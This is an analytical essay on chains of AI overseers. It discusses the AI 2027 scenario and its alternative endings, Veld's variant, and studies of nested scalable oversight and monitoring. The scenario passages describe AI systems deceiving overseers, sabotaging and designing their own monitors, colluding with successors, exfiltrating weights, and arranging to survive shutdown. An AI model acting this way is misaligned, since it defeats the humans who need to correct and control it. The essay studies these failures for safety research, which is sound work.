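Agent-3 copies still read every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but code is only part of what Agent-4 produces. A footnote calculates how much of Agent-4's thinking OpenBrain could check, measured in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of a model's calculations and normally produces one token. If OpenBrain uses 1 percent of all its compute for monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much compute per pass as Agent-4, OpenBrain can monitor a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes.

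To see where this comes from, let $b$ be the share of the company's compute that goes to monitoring, $s$ the share that goes to running Agent-4, and $r$ the monitor's cost per pass relative to Agent-4's. If checking one pass takes one pass of the monitor, the share of Agent-4's passes that OpenBrain can check is

$$c = \frac{b}{r\,s}$$

With $b = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, the answer is one tenth only if $s = 1$, which means that the company uses practically all its compute to run Agent-4. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, assumes far less. Its best guess is that automated research uses 6 percent of the company's compute in the third quarter of 2027. With $s = 0.06$, checking all of Agent-4's research work would take only three fifths of the same monitoring budget.

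Agent-4 also runs during its own training and may generate training data, which would raise $s$. The supplement allocates 22 percent each to training and data generation. If all of that also went to running Agent-4, $s$ would be 0.5 and the 1 percent budget would cover a fifth of its passes. The supplement allocates 3 percent to monitoring in that quarter, which would cover three fifths, but some of that share has to go to monitoring the models that customers use.

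A tenth is therefore a pessimistic figure, and OpenBrain's bigger problem is the quality of its monitors. With another 6 percent of its compute, a third of what it uses to serve customers, it could check all of Agent-4's research with a monitor that takes as much compute to run as Agent-4. But the only model as capable as Agent-4 is Agent-4 itself, which OpenBrain has reason to distrust.

Coverage and quality can substitute for each other up to a point. If Agent-4 commits $n$ separate acts of sabotage, and the monitor recognises an act that it sees with probability $q$, the chance of catching at least one is

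$$P = 1 - (1 - cq)^n$$

A monitor that sees a tenth of the work and recognises every act it sees has a 52 percent chance of catching at least one of seven acts. The chance is the same for a monitor that sees all the work but recognises only one act in ten. If a monitor sees a tenth of the work and recognises one act in ten, the chance falls to 7 percent.

This calculation assumes that Agent-4 ignores the monitor when choosing its acts. But Agent-4 knows how to look good to Agent-3, so it can choose sabotage that Agent-3 is almost certain to miss. The chance of detection then approaches zero as $q$ does, and more monitoring of the same kind does not help.

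### The committee votes 6–4

OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but hesitant, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. DeepCent is so close partly because Chinese spies stole a copy of Agent-2 in February. A monitor built on the still weaker Agent-1 noticed an unusual data transfer and correctly alerted the company, but the warning did not prevent the theft.

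In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public backlash, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that trusting it further carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

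The majority is right that a pause long enough for a proper investigation would sacrifice a lot of progress, since OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week with Agent-4's help. But inconclusive evidence is not in itself a reason to continue. If Agent-4 might take over the world, even a modest chance that it is scheming would justify a long delay. The majority's case holds only if losing the race would be a similarly large disaster. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the committee should pause whenever Agent-4 is more likely to take over than a pause is to make OpenBrain lose the race.

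Even that comparison is too favourable to continuing, because it assumes China would control whatever DeepCent built. DeepCent's staff face the same alignment problem with less computing power. Later in the story, their AI turns out to be misaligned too, and it makes a deal with OpenBrain's AI.

OpenBrain then edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs disappear, much as they do in Aschenbrenner's example. Training that removes the signs of scheming may have removed the scheming itself or taught the model to hide it better. OpenBrain can't tell which happened, just as it couldn't with Agent-3 in April. In the story, the warning signs came from a real problem, and the changes didn't fix it.

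### Agent-5 and the monitors that cannot follow it

Agent-4 becomes more careful and works on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. It can do most of this openly, because research on aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like research on aligning Agent-5 to the Spec. The weaker models can read most of the research, understand some of it and flag some of Agent-4's lies. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends that the work is too complicated for them and gives deliberately confusing answers. The alignment team writes more memos, adding to the many warnings that the company is already ignoring.

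By November, the people at OpenBrain depend on the AI systems to tell them what is going on, much as a company's board depends on its managers. Kokotajlo (2026) still expects something like this. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told a US Senate subcommittee that once AI companies automate their research, people will be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on explanations that AI generates. He put the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent.

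OpenBrain uses Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 to monitor Agent-5. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete. Agent-4 built Agent-5 to serve it, and the two are colluding. Agent-2, the weakest of the three monitors, does most of the monitoring to save money. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent model.

A smarter version of Agent-3 that needed less compute would be a better monitor. But Agent-3 doesn't understand the new techniques well enough to build one, and asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to do it would mean relying on the models that need monitoring. Once people and their trusted models have fallen this far behind, they need help from untrusted models to catch up.

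Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system it is trying to sabotage. It lets people read the real code, which they can't understand, because they might notice if it showed them false code. It also builds a tool that is supposed to reveal a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Engineers normally test a new instrument on cases where they already know the answer. This works for ordinary faults, but it doesn't protect against a designer who knows the test cases.

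The Oversight Committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy and leaves the monitoring system in place. Agent-5 makes sure that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop. By mid-2028, Agents 2 to 5 still nominally monitor Agent-5, and the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations. In 2030, the AI that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart jointly built kills almost everyone.

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge how speculative this part is. They compare predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They chose specific events because they would have learned less from a vague claim that a smarter system would find some way to win.

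### Which failure does the damage

The story contains four kinds of failure, which begin at different times, and OpenBrain might have avoided disaster by preventing just one or two of them. The capability gap, for example, exists from the start and widens with every model, yet the monitors never stop detecting problems. Agent-3 notices that something is wrong with Agent-4, and even in October the weaker models recognise some of its lies. However, they lose the ability to explain what they have noticed. An overseer can detect an odd pattern in work it doesn't understand, but it may need to understand the work to show that the pattern is sabotage. Much of the harm from the gap therefore comes from OpenBrain having suspicions it can't prove.

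Verification is the first part of oversight to fail. OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-3 is honest or only appears to be, even though none of its models is scheming at that point. The same inability to check lets Agent-3 pass its faults on to Agent-4, and later keeps the committee from learning whether the October fixes worked. Someone who doubts that AI systems will ever scheme could still accept this part of the story, because it requires only that training rewards models for making their work look good.

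Collusion starts too late to explain how OpenBrain got into trouble. Agent-3 never covers for Agent-4, although Agent-4 began as a copy of it. Before the vote, the closest thing to collusion is Agent-4 helping to grade its own training. Even there, AI 2027 describes goals drifting unnoticed, which sounds more like correlated errors than a conspiracy. Deliberate collusion begins only when Agent-4 monitors Agent-5. Honest reports from Agent-4 from then on might still have saved the company, but only if somebody had acted on them.

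Better AI overseers would only partly fix people's unwillingness to act on a warning. Stronger evidence would probably have helped. In the scenario's alternative ending, the committee votes to slow down, investigators prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. But to start that investigation, two of the ten committee members would have had to change their votes based on the evidence they already had.

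Good evidence also comes only when it is hard to act on. In April, OpenBrain could hold Agent-3 back and lose less progress, but the worst behavior anyone can point to is flattery and some results made to look better than they were. By October the researchers have good reason to suspect Agent-4, but it guards the company's network and does most of its research, and every week without it means losing a year of progress.

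## Alternative endings and scenarios, and what a scenario can show

In the alternative ending of *AI 2027*, two members of the Oversight Committee change their votes and OpenBrain slows down. Everything before the vote stays the same, including Agent-4's goals and the limits of the models that monitor it, so readers can roughly compare the same AI systems under different conditions. The comparison is only rough because the story changes many conditions at once, and Kokotajlo and colleagues chose how each change turns out. They wrote the race ending first and then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point.

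### How OpenBrain catches Agent-4

OpenBrain locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share, instead of shutting Agent-4 down straight away. Half a million copies then have to message each other in English on Slack. Each copy may be as misaligned as before, but they can no longer coordinate easily. The race ending treats the copies as a single actor, and locking the memory removes much of the reason for doing so.

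It also gives the weaker models something they can read. Agent-4 has told many lies, and its copies now have to invent new ones to protect the old ones. The weaker models are fast enough to read everything on Slack, so they search it for these lies, and the alignment team uses the lies they find to train a lie detector. Earlier lie detectors had given so many false alarms that AI companies ignored them.

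OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise and weakens the groupthink. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 saved at weekly intervals and ask each the same questions about its research on interpretability (working out what a model's internal computations mean). At first the copies all claim that the techniques are too complicated for people to understand, which is the simplest story and so one they can settle on without communicating. But the researchers are interpretability experts and keep asking about details, and the copies start to contradict one another.

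The team uses the new lie detector to recheck Agent-4's earlier statements. They discover that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and was hiding the results so it could use them to make its successor loyal. OpenBrain's leaders finally shut Agent-4 down and bring back Agent-3.

In the race ending, the overseers could see that something was wrong but couldn't follow the research well enough to prove it. In this ending they mostly don't have to, because someone who can't judge whether an explanation is true may still notice that two explanations contradict each other. The method has limits, since honest copies might disagree about a hard research question, and copies from different weeks know different things. It also needs people who can ask good follow-up questions, which the story makes possible by keeping Agent-4's discoveries just within human understanding. Agent-4 is also oddly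 unprepared. It had foreseen the noise test and tried to spoil it, but its copies never agreed on a detailed cover story while they still shared a memory.

### Safer-1 and Safer-2

OpenBrain still needs a model to do its research, so it returns to an early stage of Agent-2's training and builds Safer-1 without neuralese, which means the model has to think in English. The team doesn't train those thoughts to look nice, since that could teach the model to hide the bad ones. It also rewords the thoughts along the way to disrupt any coded messages, and for large tasks it uses separate copies of the model for making a plan, explaining it and carrying it out.

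Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, and Safer-1 manages 20-fold. OpenBrain therefore gives up about 50 weeks of ordinary progress for every week it works with Safer-1 instead of Agent-4. In return, it gets a model that can't plot for long without someone seeing the plot in its reasoning. Safer-1's goals are no better than Agent-4's, because OpenBrain trained it in largely the same way. At this point, the only changed assumption is that people can read the model's reasoning.

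According to a footnote in the scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-4 help train Safer-1 because people working alone can't keep up with research at this speed. This is hard to reconcile with Agent-4's shutdown, and it means that the only model known to have schemed helps build the model on which all later trust depends.

Safer-2 is supposed to have the right goals. Hundreds of alignment researchers use Safer-1 as a test bed, try many training methods, and compare each resulting model's thoughts with the Spec. An appendix suggests methods such as hiding from the model, for part of its training, that it is being trained, having AI systems debate each other, and using 40 percent of the training compute for alignment instead of 1 percent. By January 2028 Safer-2 is aligned, readable and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Provided the models' thoughts are honest, the researchers can now tell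 whether a model has the right goals or only looks good. Nobody could tell in the race ending, so training rewarded looking good.

A lot depends on that. Suppose a share $a$ of the training methods produces an aligned model, aligned models always pass the inspection of their thoughts, and misaligned ones pass with probability $e$. The chance that a model which passes is aligned is

$$P = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)e}$$

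If one method in 20 works and 1 percent of misaligned models pass, $P$ is 84 percent. If 10 percent pass, $P$ falls to 34 percent. The search may also raise $e$, because researchers who keep whichever method produces innocent-looking thoughts are selecting for models that only look innocent as well as models that are. OpenBrain's rule against training on the thoughts doesn't prevent this selection.

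After Safer-2, the chain of overseers starts again. Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, which Safer-2 can read but people can't. Safer-3 then helps build Safer-4, a superintelligence. AI systems write most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the human researchers disagree about whether to believe it. They know that if they are wrong, they will find out too late. OpenBrain still follows the 2023 plan in this ending, but it has gone back and checked the first link properly, and the later links hold by assumption.

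### The same check fails in China

DeepCent, the Chinese rival, also uses older models to check a newer one, but its check fails. In June 2028 American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests that Safer-4 designed. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. A month later it secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China at all and offers to betray it.

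The diplomats suspect that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it had effectively been running security in the data centres where they took place. By contrast, OpenBrain questioned frozen copies of Agent-4 in isolation. The difference suggests that an older overseer's chances depend heavily on who controls the computers, not only on how far behind it is.

DeepCent also could not slow down without falling further behind, so although it suspected that its previous model was misaligned, it chose a quick fix that everyone present thought would work. OpenBrain lost its whole lead by pausing, and it recovered only because the US government effectively shut down the five trailing American AI projects and sold OpenBrain most of their computing power. That raised OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times what DeepCent had.

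Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this ending as a plan, and they say it makes optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, tells Daniel Filan that the team spent a while trying to write a version in which two or three months would not be enough to solve alignment, but couldn't make the geopolitics believable.

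In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it does present as a plan. Its subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

### A rival company's AI as overseer

Agent-4 does not resist its removal in the slowdown ending. Steven Veld, who worked with the AI Futures Project through a training programme for AI safety researchers, thought it might. In his *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published in January 2026, Agent-4 resists, and OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent.

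His Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it. When worried researchers circulate their memo, it uses its role in the company's cybersecurity to let the next Chinese theft succeed, and hides its involvement. The stolen copy then joins forces with China's leading model, Deep-1, which is also misaligned. OpenBrain locks the shared memory in October, as in the slowdown ending, but a full copy of Agent-4 is already running in China.

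The President then orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a less capable but aligned model from the rival company Elaris Labs, to test each other. Elaris had found that neuralese made cheating harder to catch, so it kept its previous model's reasoning readable and switched to neuralese only when better interpretability tools were available. The Department of Energy isolates copies of both models and gives each the other's memories and logs. Within a week, the models run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise.

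Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to everything that looks suspicious about Elara-3. The human scientists can't be sure which AI is right. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because the system seems more likely than not to be misaligned.

A competitor's model is less likely than Agent-3 to share goals and blind spots with the AI it oversees. Using one doesn't solve verification, because people still have to decide which AI to believe, and the less capable one happens to be telling the truth. They avoid the mistake in the race ending because they are willing to act on what is probable but not certain.

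The overseers correctly identify Agent-4 as the culprit, but the shutdown comes too late because Agent-4 has already arranged to survive it. It gets its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of China, publishes them online, and persuades more than a dozen governments to start using it. Elara-3 eventually negotiates a settlement that leaves people and their AI with a quarter of the resources in space.

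Lifland told AXRP that Agent-4 doesn't escape in the original story because AI companies control most of the chips. An escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones inside, whereas an AI that keeps its company's trust might take over the company and then influence the government. He thought escape would make most sense for an AI that couldn't make its successor loyal, or one that other companies' aligned models could expose. If so, better overseers might make some models more likely to escape, and a company would need to improve its security before improving its monitoring.

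### Whether Agent-4 succeeds too easily

Filan objected that people find it very hard to align an AI, yet in the race ending Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 to itself at practically the first attempt. If alignment is hard, it should be hard for Agent-4 too. This objection applies to the ending's whole account of oversight.

Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are probably correlated. He replied that Agent-4 does hold back some capabilities research to give itself more time. He also guessed that it puts at least a thousand times as much good thinking into the problem as human researchers would. And passing on goals it already has may be easier than giving a model new ones.

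Filan pointed out that Agent-4 doesn't copy its own goals into Agent-5, which is a problem for that last argument. An AI that wants power for itself would not get it by building a successor that also wants power for itself, so Agent-4 builds one whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Lifland accepted that copying goals probably couldn't explain this case, and said he was most confident in the point about effort. The scenario also suggests that Agent-4 could put literal copies of itself inside the new design.

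The point about effort is plausible, but it also supports the opposing view. If a huge amount of fast, capable research is enough to align a successor, then an honest Agent-4 could do the same for people, which was the aim of the superalignment plan. If it isn't enough, Agent-4's scheme might fail as OpenBrain's did, leaving Agent-5 loyal to nobody. Neither possibility helps OpenBrain, whose automated researcher is already dishonest, but the objection weakens the story's claim that control passes smoothly from one misaligned model to the next.

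### The forecasting record

Part of the scenario's credibility comes from its lead author's forecasting record. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his co-authors on the scenario judges the forecast basically reasonable as a history of the next four years, with some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China about a year and a half later than they came, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never arrived.

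*AI 2027* has been harder to score, partly because the answer keeps changing. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best score on a test of fixing real software faults was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. (A simple average over the individual predictions would give 75 percent, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category.)

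The forecasts then got shorter. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The largest change came on 10 November. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was accelerating progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that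 large by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

That is a big change to base mainly on one report. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, and that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam disagrees more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected.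 He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less of it, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

Almost none of this tests the story's claims about oversight, and a forecaster can be right about the speed of AI progress but wrong about whether Agent-3 could have understood Agent-4. The predictions whose dates have passed go no further than Agent-1, and the few about alignment are modest. One is that chatbots would no longer misbehave as wildly as some did in 2023 and 2024, though the graders acknowledge that the "MechaHitler" incident may be a counterexample.

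In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs about three months to replace Agent-4 with a model of the same ability. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, but the graders found that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. A real company that paused alone for three months would probably lose its lead before the replacement was ready, and a government would have to hold back several strong competitors, as in Veld's version.

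### What a story can establish

Lifland told AXRP that the alignment techniques in the scenario are existence proofs, meaning plausible examples that the authors are prepared to defend. He gave the particular goals they chose for the misaligned AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Any long story is unlikely to happen exactly as written. If each of ten events is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. The outcome can still be much more likely than the story, because other sequences of events may lead to it.

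A writer who chooses the most likely event at every step can leave out something that is more likely than not to happen eventually. In Lifland's example, a very strange event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. The writer would leave it out every month, although it has a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years. The authors therefore included some events that they thought were individually improbable. This is sensible for a story, but it means that readers can't infer a probability from the scenario.

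The misalignment in the story has even less support. The team built numerical models for computing power and the speed of AI progress, but none for alignment. Lifland said that the misalignment was roughly what the team already expected when it began, and that he is confused about how likely alignment is to go well. The story shows how oversight could fail if training goes wrong in a certain way, but it adds very little evidence that training will go wrong that way.

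Several stories together are also weak evidence if the same people shaped them. Veld's scenario differs from *AI 2027* for most of its length but ends with a similar treaty, enforced by a jointly designed AI. He tried two other endings first and ran into problems with both. The similarity might reveal something about the situation, but he borrowed the treaty AI from *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo helped him choose the main events, and he admits that he may have lacked imagination. Lifland is disappointed that other people have produced so few strong alternatives.

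Scenarios are more useful for finding out what a plan takes for granted. A plan can say that trusted models will check the next generation, but someone writing a story has to decide who guards the computers during the check and what the company does if the result is unclear. Kokotajlo and colleagues' failure to write a believable longer pause is informative for the same reason, though it may partly reflect their views of geopolitics. They have asked AI companies to write their own scenarios of about ten pages, starting from the present or from any point in *AI 2027*. Most of the people they had spoken to at the leading companies did not expect to need a slowdown, so a scenario by those people would have to explain how the first automated researcher turns out honest without one.

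## Mathematical models of the capability gap

Estimating how likely a chain of AI overseers is to fail requires estimating how likely each link is to fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends trying to quantify how likely each promising strategy for controlling AI is to succeed. Its example is the work of Engels and colleagues on nested scalable oversight, their name for bootstrapping. They point out that American regulators already set numerical risk limits for other dangerous technologies. A nuclear reactor, for instance, must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

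### A game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They had language models play against each other in both roles. They then gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role, chosen to fit the observed win rates as closely as possible. They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena.

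They expected skill at a game to grow with general ability, but only within limits. A toddler loses every game of chess, and a slightly cleverer toddler does too. At the other extreme, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so neither would gain from being cleverer still. Between these limits, Engels and colleagues assume a straight line. If $g$ is a model's general rating, its rating in the game is

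$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ measures how much a model's rating in the game rises as its general rating rises. With a slope of 2, a model that gains 100 points of general rating gains 200 points in the game.

Engels and colleagues found this shape when they asked models to write programs that play a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with one and then answering every move of $k$ with $5-k$. Models below a certain general rating wrote uniformly poor programs. Above that rating, the programs improved steadily until models found the winning strategy, after which no further improvement was possible.

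For the oversight games, the researchers chose between a straight line and versions with a plateau at the bottom, the top or both. They used the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises every extra parameter.

### What the four games measure

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer, who eliminates a player each night. Each day, the players talk and then vote on whom to expel. More capable models played both roles better but improved faster as villagers than as killers, which is encouraging for oversight.

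Backdoor Code is closer to the job a monitor would do at a company. A Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes a set of hidden tests but gives a wrong answer to one input the Houdini chooses. The Guard reads the altered program five times and takes a majority vote on whether it contains a backdoor. Guards started with an advantage, but Houdinis gained more from extra ability. More capable Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those of weaker models. Much of the Houdinis' improvement should therefore stop once nearly all their backdoors work. The scoring ignores false alarms, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose.

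Wargames simulates a fictional AI company over five months. Each month the company's AI and its monitor both propose five actions, and a narrator, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides what happens. At the end the narrator judges whether the AI has escaped. Better monitors won more often, while better escape artists hardly did. Engels and colleagues suggest that this may be because all the models used similar strategies. The narrator may also have been a limit, since a brilliant plan only works if Gemini 2.0 Flash recognises it as one. (It had some fixed ideas: a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma turned up in 12 percent of the transcripts.)

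In Debate, two Houdinis argue opposite sides of a question and a Guard picks the winner. More capable models were better judges but not better debaters.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general Elo points above the first overseer, given the best number of intermediate steps. They estimated success rates of 13.5 percent in Mafia, 51.7 percent in Debate, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

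Success generally falls further as the target gets stronger. Engels and colleagues reported in a summary of an earlier version of the work that success drops to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. In the later version, Debate is an exception, with success leveling off at about 50 percent, or chance.

These figures are extrapolations. The 14 models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no Guard faced a Houdini more than 274 points above it. The estimates also assume that the lines continue without a plateau. The 9.4 percent for Wargames must mostly reflect how badly the first monitor does against any opponent, rather than the size of the gap, because stronger Houdinis have almost no advantage over weaker ones in that game.

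### When smaller steps help

Suppose a company trusts one model and wants to oversee another that is $D$ general Elo points stronger. The trusted model could oversee the stronger one directly. It could also start a chain in which each model oversees the next stronger one until the last oversees the target, but this works only if every step succeeds.

The simplest case is one in which both roles have a slope of 1. Let $A$ be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning the number of points by which a Guard outranks a Houdini of the same general ability. With $n$ equal steps, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

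$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

This is the formula that Engels and colleagues derive, with $D - A$ in place of their gap in game ratings between the first Guard and the final Houdini. (Their general version numbers the games from 0 to $n-1$ but multiplies from 1 to $n$. The slip makes no difference here, because every step has the same odds when the slopes are equal.)

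The following table is an illustration of the formula for a 400-point gap, not a measurement of any real system.

| Number of steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 36.7% | 89.9% |

If the overseer has no built-in advantage, splitting the gap into smaller steps always makes oversight less likely to succeed. Let $x$ be the odds against the overseer at each of $n$ equal steps. Adding Elo gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds against the overseer in one large step are $x^n$. The large step succeeds with probability $1/(1+x^n)$, and the chain of small steps succeeds with probability $1/(1+x)^n$. Expanding $(1+x)^n$ gives $1 + x^n$ plus other positive terms, so the chain's probability is lower.

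Even a real advantage may not be enough. Two steps beat one only if

$$10^{D/800}\left(1 - 10^{-A/400}\right) > 2$$

For a 400-point gap, two steps are better than one only if the overseer's built-in advantage exceeds about 174 points, the level at which it beats an equally capable opponent 73 percent of the time. For gaps below about 241 points, two steps are never better than one, however large the advantage.

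Each added step makes every contest easier for the overseer but adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues show that as the overseer's advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches $D\ln(10)/400$, where $D$ is the capability gap in points. That is 2.3 steps for a 400-point gap and 8.6 for a 1,500-point gap. A company therefore isn't necessarily safer if it releases slightly better models every few weeks and has each one check the next. It might be safer to have an older trusted model check a release several versions ahead.

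How quickly each side improves with extra ability matters as much as the starting advantage. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gain more from extra ability than Houdinis do, so the overseer's position improves along the chain and longer chains work better as the gap grows. Backdoor Code is more worrying because Guards start ahead but Houdinis catch up. Engels and colleagues found a "Goldilocks zone" of moderate gaps in which two steps work best. A single step is best for smaller and larger gaps, though its chance of success is low when the gap is large. A company in this position would see its first few rounds of oversight go well and might wrongly conclude that later rounds would too.

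### How failure compounds over generations

If oversight has a 99 percent chance of succeeding in each of ten generations, it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in all ten. At 95 percent per generation, the overall chance falls to 60 percent, and at 90 percent it falls to 35 percent. For a 90 percent chance over ten generations, each overseer would need to be about 790 Elo points ahead of the system it oversees in the oversight game, despite being less capable overall.

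Engels and colleagues also consider a world that has to repeat the whole process regularly. If one round of nested oversight fails with probability $p$, a round takes place every $\tau$ years, and any failure is permanent, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If rounds happen every six months and each has a 10 percent chance of failure, this half-life is 3.3 years. Reducing the chance of failure to 1 percent raises it to 34 years. Holding rounds once a year instead would double either figure, which is a simple argument for slowing down even if nobody improves oversight.

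The researchers suggest that success rates in more realistic games could be used to estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. That estimate would be too pessimistic unless every system in the chain were trying to escape, as the Houdinis in the games are instructed to do. Suppose instead that 1 in 20 new models schemes and the overseer catches half the schemers. Oversight then fails 2.5 percent of the time at each step, and a ten-step chain succeeds 78 percent of the time. If all ten models schemed, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The games measure how well an overseer copes with a schemer, but the risk of losing control also depends on how often training produces one.

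### What the chain takes for granted

Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only single steps and that dependencies could make errors grow or shrink along a real chain. If all ten overseers succeed or fail for the same reason, a 90 percent chance at each step means a 90 percent chance for the whole chain, rather than the 35 percent that multiplication gives. Shared causes can also make failure more likely, since an overseer with a slight fault may be poor at noticing the same fault in its successor.

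The chain also treats a model that passes its check as completely trustworthy. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, models repeatedly trained on their own safe outputs became less safe over successive rounds, even though the first model had not looked unsafe. The effect appeared in two model families of up to 32 billion parameters. The experiments don't test nested oversight, because the models were trained on their own outputs rather than used to train stronger successors. But they suggest how every link might pass while the chain as a whole fails. If each check only compares a model's safety with its predecessor's, a small decline can pass every time. Comparing each model with the first one as well would make the total decline easier to see.

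Another simplification is that a single number for general ability determines how good an overseer is. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, as monitors for an assistant that might reveal one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type where an address should be. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged 60.9 percent, when guessing would have given 50. The more capable models weren't noticeably better, though with only nine models the study could have detected only a strong relationship between capability and monitoring performance.

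Telling the monitors what to look for closed 61 percent of the shortfall. In the chain model's terms, the instruction raised the overseer's built-in advantage without making it more capable. This is encouraging for nested oversight because that advantage determines whether a chain is worth building.

Xu also shows that some problems are beyond any monitor that reads a single transcript. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of transcripts from clean and leaking runs. No monitor's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two kinds of run) can exceed

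$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

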